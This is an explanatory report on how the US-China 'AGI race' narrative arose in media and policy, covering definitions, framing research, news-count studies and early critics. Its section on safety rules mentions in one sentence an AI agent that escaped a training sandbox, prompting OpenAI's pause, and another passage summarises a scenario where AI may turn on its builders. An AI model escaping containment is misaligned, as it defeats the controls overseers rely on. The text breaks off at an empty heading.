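# The AGI race in public discourse: how media and elites came to describe AGI as a contest between nations, and what the evidence shows

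## What the race story claims

The AGI race is the idea that the United States and China are competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence, and that the winner will gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage. Executives, officials and journalists have described AI development this way since about 2017. Defenders think the idea accurately describes a great-power rivalry, while critics think American companies largely invented it. They often misunderstand each other, partly because "AGI" and "race" each have several meanings.

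### AGI and related terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which people and which tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans as the standard. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, uses the average person. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) compares these definitions and adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an extremely vague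 term.

Some of the vagueness about AGI comes from confusing breadth of ability with level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Musser uses this contrast in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* to explain how some researchers can hold that AGI arrived years ago. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test. The announcements did not end the contest. Rendall and colleagues cite a news report of 14 September in which President Trump says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

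Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person at nearly all cognitive work. Many versions of the race story don't distinguish it from AGI, on the theory that an AGI could do AI research and quickly make itself much more capable.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the class by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power behind it, so models drop out of the class as better ones appear. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Weights are the numbers that hold what a model has learned in training (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that a developer cannot take weights back after publishing them. Open weights matter to claims about winning the race because a country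 that trails can download a leader's open-weight model and adapt it.

### Who tells the story

The best-known people who tell the race story run AI laboratories. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Investors tell the story too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI.

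Politicians in both parties tell the race story. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, held a hearing in 2025 on "Winning the AI Race", and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it "will fall behind everywhere". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. Former officials and think tanks supply much of the detailed reasoning. Transformer names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who chaired a national commission on AI, along with the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded both institutions. Transformer, which published an attack on the race story, discloses that the foundation is its main funder too.

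News outlets repeat the race story and sometimes question it in the same article. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reported Trump's vow to win alongside the observation that the contest had "no clear prize or finish line".

Many of the people warning about an AGI race stand to gain from the alarm, through contracts, lighter rules or rising share prices. Transformer acknowledges that others are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Self-interest helps explain why people repeat a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

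### How a frame works

Communication researchers would call the race story a frame. The standard definition comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which describes framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable or memorable. A full frame defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgment and suggests a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy.

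A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told subjects that a disease would kill 600 people and offered two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 percent chose the certain option. When the same option was worded as "400 people will die", only 22 percent chose it.

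In the race frame, the problem is that America's lead is in danger; the main cause is China's ambition, with regulation at home contributing; the moral contest is between democracy and autocracy; and the remedy is speed. People who accept this frame can still disagree about how to apply the remedy. Biden's officials wanted to cut China off from advanced chips, while several of Trump's preferred to make the world, including China, depend on American ones. Entman describes something similar before the 1991 Gulf War, when American news presented a choice between war now and sanctions with war likely later, and rarely mentioned negotiation.

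China's refusal of an American chip can be reported as part of a race to AGI or as ordinary trade policy. Washington was willing to sell China Nvidia's H200 chip, which Graylin reckons is about twice as good as what China's Huawei makes, but Beijing declined. A reporter who sees a race might write that Beijing is reducing its dependence on American hardware so that nobody can stop it from reaching AGI, and that Washington must build faster. A trade reporter might write that Beijing is keeping out a foreign product to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers, as governments often do, and that trade negotiators should handle the matter. Both reports could be factually accurate. Graylin takes the refusal as proof that the two countries are running different races, because a country in a hurry would have bought the faster chip. That overstates the evidence a little, since a government that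 expected a long race and feared that Washington might later cut off supplies could also have refused.

Critics of the race story sometimes forget Entman's caution that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers have adopted it, because readers bring their own beliefs.

### Four meanings of "race"

The arms race is the oldest of these comparisons. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, traces the idea to the naval rivalry between Britain and its European competitors in the late nineteenth century. One side built warships, the others matched them, and anyone could count the ships. Lewis argues that AI fits this model poorly because it is a software tool built mostly by private firms seeking profit. That seems right about the laboratories, but armed forces do compete over AI. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, reports that a Pentagon system running partly on Anthropic's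 Claude helped planners select over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026.

"Race" can also mean a rivalry in innovation, over who has the better researchers, patents, chips and companies. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They found economic aims and concern for status as well as security, and cooperation as well as competition. They prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race". Such a contest doesn't have to end, and both sides can gain at once.

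Another version of the race is to put AI into everyday use across the economy. Economists call this kind of spread diffusion, and a country can lead in it without owning the best model. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, point out that China leads the world in installing industrial robots. Diffusion abroad counts too. David Sacks, as the White House's AI czar, said that if 80 percent of the world used American technology, "that's winning".

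The race to AGI is the only version of the race with a finish line, and it has the highest stakes. Kahl and Mitre, who believe the competition with China is real and intense, think the United States has a narrow lead in this race but is in a far more precarious position in the others.

Speakers often switch between these meanings within a page. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promises economic and military benefits to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", a goal that depends on wide adoption and has no end date. It then compares the contest to the space race, which for most people ended with the Moon landing. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) singles out that comparison as the point where the race metaphor fails. The practical danger is that people present evidence about one race as evidence about another. Data on robot installations, for example,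 can show a good deal about Chinese factories but very little about whether Beijing wants AGI.

### Five claims to check

The strongest version of the story, in which America must reach AGI first and cannot afford to slow down, bundles together several claims. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint: people argue over whether to race and leave the other steps as background assumptions. Spelled out, the claims are these:

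1. There are two runners, the United States and China.
2. Both want the same finish, which is AGI.
3. Whoever arrives first gains a lasting advantage.
4. The contest is close.
5. Safety rules slow the runner who adopts them.

Identifying the competitors in the AGI race requires knowing who makes the decisions and who pays, including who owns the companies, how much funding comes from the state, and how far governments control computing power. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two simultaneous races, one among roughly five companies and another between the superpowers. A harsher view, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies. If the competitors are mostly American firms, American law could slow nearly all of them together.

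Speeches are weak evidence of whether China is pursuing the same goal, and budgets are better evidence. Choices that slow its progress, such as refusing the H200 chip, are stronger evidence still, though they need interpreting. Analysts disagree about what the record shows. Rendall and colleagues find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", whereas Späth calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for both powers. Any answer should also be dated, since governments change their minds.

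The race story depends most on the claim that the winner would gain a lasting advantage, which nobody can test directly before AGI exists. Its defenders speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to achieve lasting dominance over all rivals. The available evidence is indirect and concerns how long earlier leads lasted, how fast methods leak, and whether AI that improves AI would pull away from its pursuers. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Arbel and Tokson cite o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, which was released in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but attribute those leads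 to factories and tacit skill, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. The defenders' best reply is that AI could improve itself. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this, but Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI engineers.

The claim that the race is close looks like the easiest to measure. Researchers can compare test scores, release dates, prices and usage, and on most counts Chinese frontier models trail American ones by months. But the answer depends on the measure. In CEPA's *Who is winning the AI race*, capability and capital favour the United States, while cost and industrial capacity favour China. Closeness is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the winner keeps the prize, because if followers keep arriving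 within months, being first has brought little advantage so far. Anyone who holds both claims has to believe that the final stage will differ from all the earlier ones, most likely because self-improvement turns a lead of months into a permanent one.

Cruz urged America to outrace China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", a remark that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents as typical of the argument against safety rules. Testing that argument requires figures on delay and compliance costs, and comparisons between places with different rules. Evidence from China seems to count against Cruz. Graylin says its regulator has checked more than 700 models before release and that the rules have not slowed developers much, though there is no unregulated China for comparison. Evidence from OpenAI supports Cruz's side. The company paused training and testing of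 its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent had escaped a training sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI paused while its rivals continued. A rule binding every American laboratory would remove much of the disadvantage against domestic rivals, though it might still leave them at a disadvantage against China. The effect also depends on the kind of rule, since a halt to training would obviously cause substantial delay, while a duty to label AI-made videos might not.

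### How hype and doom warnings feed the story

Promoters who hype AI and doomsayers who warn about it both assert the two premises the race story needs, that AGI is near and that it will be immensely powerful. Hype here means claims about AI's power or nearness that go beyond the evidence available when someone makes them. A doom warning is a public statement that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Although promoters want to win people's support and doomsayers want to frighten them, either set of claims leads to the advice to build AGI first once people believe that a rival will not stop.

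*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) connects promises about AGI to projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that Trump endorsed and that its backers justified by the need to stay competitive. Calling a forecast hype requires care, because a bold forecast may be correct. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and anyone who called AGI near had far more evidence than in 2017.

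Warnings of AI catastrophe promote the race story less directly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists an "AI race" among nations and corporations as one of the dangers, and so presents the race as a fact while deploring it. *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, goes further. Its characters see signs that their AI may turn on them but keep building because otherwise "they will catastrophically lose to China", a line quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. Kokotajlo's group predicted such a race without endorsing it, but a reader who already fears China can take the scenario as a reason to hurry.

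The same warnings are also the basis of the most serious objection to racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state which rushes to superintelligence may lose control of it, and would then suffer along with everyone else. Whether fear of AGI leads people to support racing or stopping depends largely on what they expect the other side to do. Graylin describes an interview in which Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they would like to slow down but that China would not.

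## 2016 to 2021: how the race story began and how often the news told it

The race story developed between 2016 and 2021, when it was mainly about AI industries, surveillance and weapons. AGI entered the story largely through OpenAI's private lobbying. Officials, executives and commentators quickly adopted the story, but researchers who counted race language found it in only a small share of news articles about AI.

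### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. Many experts had expected humans to stay ahead at the board game for another decade. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top-ranked player. Two months later China's government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, joined these events into one story in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and compared the government's plan to President Kennedy's call for a Moon landing.

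AlphaGo didn't start Chinese AI policy, though it may have added urgency. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the state set any targets. The government also already had a three-year AI programme.

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The targets for the size of the core AI industry were 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, and a trillion by 2030.

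Parts of the plan do suggest a government in a race. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to have a "first-mover advantage". It said China had to seize the initiative because the major developed countries were already drawing up national strategies. The Obama White House had published a national AI research plan the previous October. Americans would soon cite the Chinese plan in much the same way, as a reason to hurry.

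The State Council also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few top researchers. The council wanted companies rather than ministries to choose the technology, and it encouraged open-source sharing and research with foreigners. Much of the document concerns factories, health care, the ageing population and maintaining social order. It also discusses national defence throughout, including the exchange of research between civilian and military institutions.

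The plan is strong evidence that Beijing wanted to lead in AI, but much weaker evidence that it wanted to reach AGI first. Its long list of research topics includes human-machine systems that would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But its headline targets concern industrial output and international standing, and a breakthrough at a single laboratory would not meet them.

### The story reaches Washington

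*A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) says that some Americans saw the plan as the start of a new technological contest. Transformer also dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. It cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Paul Scharre's *Killer Apps*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019, described that view as commonplace in the world's capitals. According to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, people in Washington spoke of the Cold War almost daily and often compared competition in AI to an arms race.

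Sam Altman was already telling an AGI version of the story in private, according to an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The *New Yorker* published it in April 2026, and Semafor summarised it in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that the investigation found Altman had repeatedly told American intelligence officials, from 2017, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that American intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official who looked into the claim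 concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

In the same year Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, proposed what colleagues came to call the "countries plan". He considered playing world powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described the idea as a "prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does what is safest for itself, and both end up worse off than if they had trusted each other. Here, each government would pay OpenAI because it feared that the others would. The company dropped the idea months later, after some employees threatened to quit.

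These accounts appeared nearly nine years after the events, and some of the witnesses are anonymous. The lack of evidence for a Chinese project doesn't prove that Altman knew his claim was false, though his answer about sources was unconvincing. The episode is good evidence that people at OpenAI saw early on that a rival could help them raise money. The pitch was private, so it can't explain why the race story caught on in the press.

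Mark Zuckerberg told the race story in public in April 2018, though he didn't mention AGI. The Senate had summoned him after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Transformer quotes him calling Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and warning that if Washington restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government and had jogged around Tiananmen Square. The change of tone suited his argument against restrictions, but his warning about facial recognition had some basis, since China's State Council had claimed a world lead in visual recognition.

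Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* came out that September. Lee argued that researchers had already made the big discovery, deep learning, and that the race now was to apply it. He thought China was well placed because it had huge amounts of data, ruthless entrepreneurs and a helpful government. He doubted that AGI was close, but his book gave American readers a memorable picture of two superpowers with everyone else far behind.

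### The commission under Eric Schmidt

Congress gave the race story official standing. It created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the annual defence bill in August 2018, according to the Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021). Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other thirteen members included Safra Catz, the head of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Both parties in Congress nominated members, according to the membership list NSCAI published.

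The commission published its 756-page final report in March 2021. In the introductory *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Americans that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and they expected federal spending to eventually reach hundreds of billions. The letter doesn't mention AGI. The commission also recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, a policy that Washington greatly expanded from October 2022.

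Some commissioners worked for companies that could expect to sell the government the computing power and software the commission was telling it to buy. Moore and Horvitz abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. These ties are a reason to check the spending proposals closely.

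### How often the news told the story

*Beyond The AI Arms Race*, an essay by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding published in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2018, reported that a Google search for "AI arms race" gave fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018. It also reported that the news database LexisNexis gained an article on the subject virtually every week. But that is only about fifty articles a year, and newspapers and press agencies were publishing thousands about AI. The Google results also include pages that criticize the phrase.

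CSET, the Georgetown research centre, made a more careful count in *Mainframes* (2020). It collected more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019, published by the news agency Reuters and two American publications, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. It looked for a "competition frame", which it defined as any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all counted.

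The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. CSET's researchers also recorded why each writer or speaker used the frame. Most used it to explain the state of the world, while a growing minority used it to urge action or brought it up to criticise it. In the United States, those urging action came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Pentagon. Abroad, the French and Russian governments stood out for using the frame this way.

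CSET then repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021). The researchers searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. To detect the competition frame, they used a computer to search for terms such as "arms race", "rivalry", "battle" and "strategic advantage" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. They compared the results with those for three other frames, each with its own list of terms.

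| Frame | Picture of AI | Articles, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year the share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between governments or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | Machines replace human labour | 688 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | AI brings enormous growth and wealth | 670 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | Weapons choose and attack targets without supervision | 480 | 0.2% | 2015 |

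Competition was easily the most common of the four frames, appearing in just over half (1,702) of the 3,207 articles that contained any of them. But those were only 1.4 percent of all the articles that mentioned AI. More than 95 percent had none of the four frames, and many of those were financial reports or product announcements.

The number of articles with the competition frame climbed after 2015 along with AI news in general, but their share of AI articles fell and then levelled out. Of the 1,702 cases found, 728 were from 2020. By simple division, about 56,000 of the 125,567 articles on AI were also from that year. Some of the growth may come from sources that LexisNexis added over the years, which Imbrie and colleagues did not correct for.

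The 2015 peak is hard to reconcile with accounts that date the race story from AlphaGo or the Chinese plan. One likely explanation is that the search counted rivalries between companies, which did not depend on the plan. Another is the campaign against autonomous weapons, in which thousands of researchers signed an open letter in July 2015 warning against a military AI arms race. News reports about the letter would have matched the search. There were also far fewer articles about AI in those years, so a few dozen could change the percentage substantially.

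Imbrie and colleagues suggest that foreign policy publications adopted the competition frame first and that outlets for general readers later converged on it. The evidence for this is weak, because they infer the shift partly by comparing their large collection with the three publications in the earlier count, and one of those three, *Foreign Affairs*, contributed almost nothing. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021), which used articles that CSET supplied from the same publications and years, lists only 55 *Foreign Affairs* articles on AI, only one of which used the frame.

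### What keyword counts miss

The 20-character limit is strict. A sentence such as "Beijing wants to overtake America in artificial intelligence by 2030" clearly expresses the race story but contains none of the search terms that Imbrie and colleagues list. They read a sample of 250 articles to check for misses and found six, which they considered a small number. But if the same rate held for the roughly 122,000 articles without a frame, the search missed about 2,900, nearly as many as it found. That estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, and it includes misses for all four frames.

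Human readers found more race language than the keyword search did. Ghosh and Loustaunau, who were building software to detect the competition frame automatically, paid annotators to read thousands of articles. The annotators found the frame in 649 of 9,984 AI articles from LexisNexis, or 6.5 percent, which is more than four times the share in the keyword count. The share was 7.1 percent for Reuters and 8 percent for *Defense One*. The two LexisNexis collections cover somewhat different years and sources, so the gap doesn't directly measure what the search missed. The annotators also applied the frame broadly, counting even a sentence that said the Chinese company iFlyTek often beats Facebook and IBM in speech-processing competitions.

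All these counts mix rivalry between countries with rivalry between companies. In the articles that Imbrie and colleagues classed as competition, Google was the organisation mentioned most often, and foreign governments made up only 1.4 percent of the organisations mentioned. The phrase "battle for talent" can describe two firms in the same Californian town competing for staff. The share of articles about a race between the United States and China must therefore be smaller than the totals, perhaps much smaller.

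The choice of sources, by contrast, makes the overall average understate how often readers of a serious newspaper met race language. LexisNexis did not include the *Wall Street Journal* or the *Washington Post*, two papers that politicians and investors read closely. It did include press release distributors, and three of them, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 43 percent of the AI articles. Many of those articles were product advertisements. In a rough comparison based on the published figures, about 1 percent of PR Newswire's AI items contained the competition frame, against roughly 3 percent at *Forbes* and the *New York Times*. Even at the *New York Times*, though, killer robots appeared slightly more often than competition.

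Counting also gives no weight to prominence, so a front-page interview with a senator counts the same as a sentence at the bottom of a business story. It also doesn't measure whether readers believed what they read, which researchers began to test with a survey experiment in 2018.

### How newspapers presented the rivalry

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A ‘New Arms Race’?*, asked how newspapers portrayed the contest rather than how often they mentioned it. They compared 3,055 texts from the *Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post*, an English-language paper in Hong Kong. They read some of the texts themselves and analysed the full set by computer, using a dictionary of terms for each frame and named entity recognition, software that picks out the names of people, organisations and places. This let them link descriptions of AI to the countries and companies named in the same texts.

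Both newspapers presented AI as powerful and useful for many purposes, but they differed in their treatment of risk and conflict. The *Washington Post* was more critical of AI, while the *South China Morning Post* presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. Nguyen and Hekman attribute these differences to the newspapers' cultural settings.

Ownership may also matter, since the Chinese technology company Alibaba owned the Hong Kong paper and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owned the *Washington Post*. Two papers can't represent two countries, especially when one is an English-language paper outside mainland China. But the comparison does show that newspapers can report the same rivalry without treating it as the same kind of threat.

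Piper and Pearman (2026) extended the measurement to the ChatGPT years in *The Many Morals of AI*. They collected 12,924 articles, published between January 2022 and September 2024, from twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and 4,000 served as a comparison. They used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state each article's moral in one sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. Human readers checked a sample of 100 and judged most of the keywords at least moderately relevant.

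A third of North American articles about AI were negative, against 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. North American articles drew morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias more often than articles elsewhere, and morals about "competitiveness", "progress" and "cooperation" less often. At first sight, the lower share for "competitiveness" counts against the idea that American news was preoccupied with a race.

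Much of this caution has little to do with AI. North American articles on other subjects were even more negative, at 41 percent. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same emotional tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5.

Their results are also consistent with plenty of race language. They recorded each story's lesson, and a report that China was about to overtake America might well end in a lesson about "security", which they classed as a cautionary moral. Their comparison shows how North American coverage differs from coverage elsewhere, but not whether race stories made up 1 percent or 10 percent of American articles. The articles they studied end in September 2024, four months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that set off a new wave of race headlines.

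From 2012 to 2020, news about AI was mostly about business, and a race was the most common political way of presenting it. Annotators found race language almost as often in Reuters as in the specialist outlet *Defense One*, but Reuters mostly described a competition, while arguments that America had to act were more common in *Defense One*. Officials, senators and executives were the main people using the race to urge action, and they could have a large effect with few words. Schmidt's commission, for example, needed to persuade Congress, and another thousand articles in the business press would have done little to help.

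### The first critics

Criticism started within months of the Chinese plan. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in November 2017, distinguished the risks of race talk from the risks of an actual race. An actual race could push developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict between states more likely. Talk of a race can have similar effects before any race exists, because people who believe a rival is rushing have a reason to rush themselves. Somebody winning is a separate danger, since a decisive strategic advantage would concentrate enormous power in a few hands, whichever country they belonged to.

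These dangers call for different remedies. If the danger comes only from talk of a race, leaders and researchers can choose other words, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration. If states really are racing, governments will also need safety agreements that each side can check. The danger that comes from victory would remain even if the winner had been careful during the race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the race rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's announced goals and companies' competition for a small pool of researchers.

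Their argument spread quickly among people who studied the ethics of AI. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeated the warning in stronger form, arguing that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely. This slightly overstates the case, because better information can correct a false story about a rival but may not stop a real one.

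Some of the critics worked on national security. Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Washington think tank CNAS, feared that governments would rush unsafe systems into use because they believed they were in a race. He thought this was a greater danger to any country than falling behind. Zwetsloot and colleagues warned against treating AI as a zero-sum contest, in which one country's gain is another's loss. They also recorded how much Americans disagreed about China's strength. Dean Garfield, who led a trade group for technology companies, had called fears of a Chinese edge "grounded in hysteria".

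Pascal and Hwang (2019) responded to the Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who had said in a televised debate that America was "in the process of potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". Yang had cited Beijing's access to data and investment in research. Pascal and Hwang agreed that China's strengths were real and ought to worry Americans, and said the same of the commission's interim report. But they called the arms race frame "both wrong and counterproductive" and wanted a mix of competition and cooperation.

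Later critics paid more attention to how race talk portrayed China. Kerry McInerney, in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), argued that American talk of an AI arms race draws on the old racist idea of a "yellow peril", an Asian threat to Western civilisation. People can describe a real government programme in prejudiced language, so McInerney's argument is more relevant to the harm the language does, and the threats it leads people to imagine, than to whether the rivalry exists.

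*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the academic and policy literature on the closely related idea of an AI cold war. It finds that officials and policy commentators promoted the idea largely by treating AI as a matter of national security. Critics replied that the idea exaggerated China's abilities, served technology firms and defence contractors, and encouraged the military build-up it described. The paper adds that a story about two superpowers leaves out every other country, including those of the Global South.

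By then the debate also covered regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that arms race talk weakens rules at home and reduces international efforts to "toothless statements of principle".

### The commission's case that the rivalry was real

Schmidt and Work explained why they thought the rivalry was real, though they did not answer their critics by name. They believed China when it said it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. They judged that China was already America's equal in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications. Schmidt said the commission's research had found massive Chinese investment and "every reason to think that the competition with China will increase", as Defense One (2021) reported. Work warned that the American military could lose its technical advantage within a decade unless it adopted AI faster.

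They also argued that the competition was about values, because the Chinese government was using AI for surveillance and repression at home and, increasingly, abroad. They said the country that led in AI would have more influence over how other governments used it, so democracies needed to set the rules together. This argument is the hardest one for critics who see the race as a sales pitch to explain, because Chinese surveillance exists regardless of what American companies say about it.

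The commission used the race metaphor more carefully than its slogans suggest. NSCAI's *Final Report* states that the contest "is not like the space race to the moon". Schmidt and Work wanted to "race together with partners" on projects such as finding vaccines. According to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, the commission thought America could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology. It warned that dramatic steps to break those ties could be costly for Americans and would be felt around the world.

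The two sides disagreed less about China than their slogans suggest. Pascal and Hwang accepted that China was a serious competitor, and the commission accepted that some cooperation should continue. They disagreed about the effect of telling Americans that they had to win. Schmidt and Work thought the government was moving too slowly and that Congress wouldn't pay for research, chip factories and training without a sense of urgency. The critics thought the same urgency would make both countries less careful and less willing to cooperate.

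The commission had a good case that the rivalry existed, but a weaker one that any country could stay ahead for long. In the same letter that called for victory, Schmidt and Work described AI as "dual-use, often open-source, and diffusing rapidly". When a technology spreads that easily, governments have good reason to keep up with their rivals and prepare their defences, but any lead is harder to keep.

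## 2022 to 2024: extinction warnings and the argument for reaching AGI first

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next two years public discussion shifted from leadership in AI to AGI. Schmidt's commission had asked for research money and chip factories. After ChatGPT, Transformer reports, three newer ideas became popular in American policy circles: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a month before ChatGPT's release, and these ideas gave officials another reason to keep the restrictions.

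Some people in Silicon Valley had held such views for years. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) recorded how quickly these views reached heads of government. By September 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak had spoken of the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies. President Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", and the subject had come up at the UN Security Council. Two public warnings that spring had already drawn wide attention to the subject.

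### The pause letter and the reply about China

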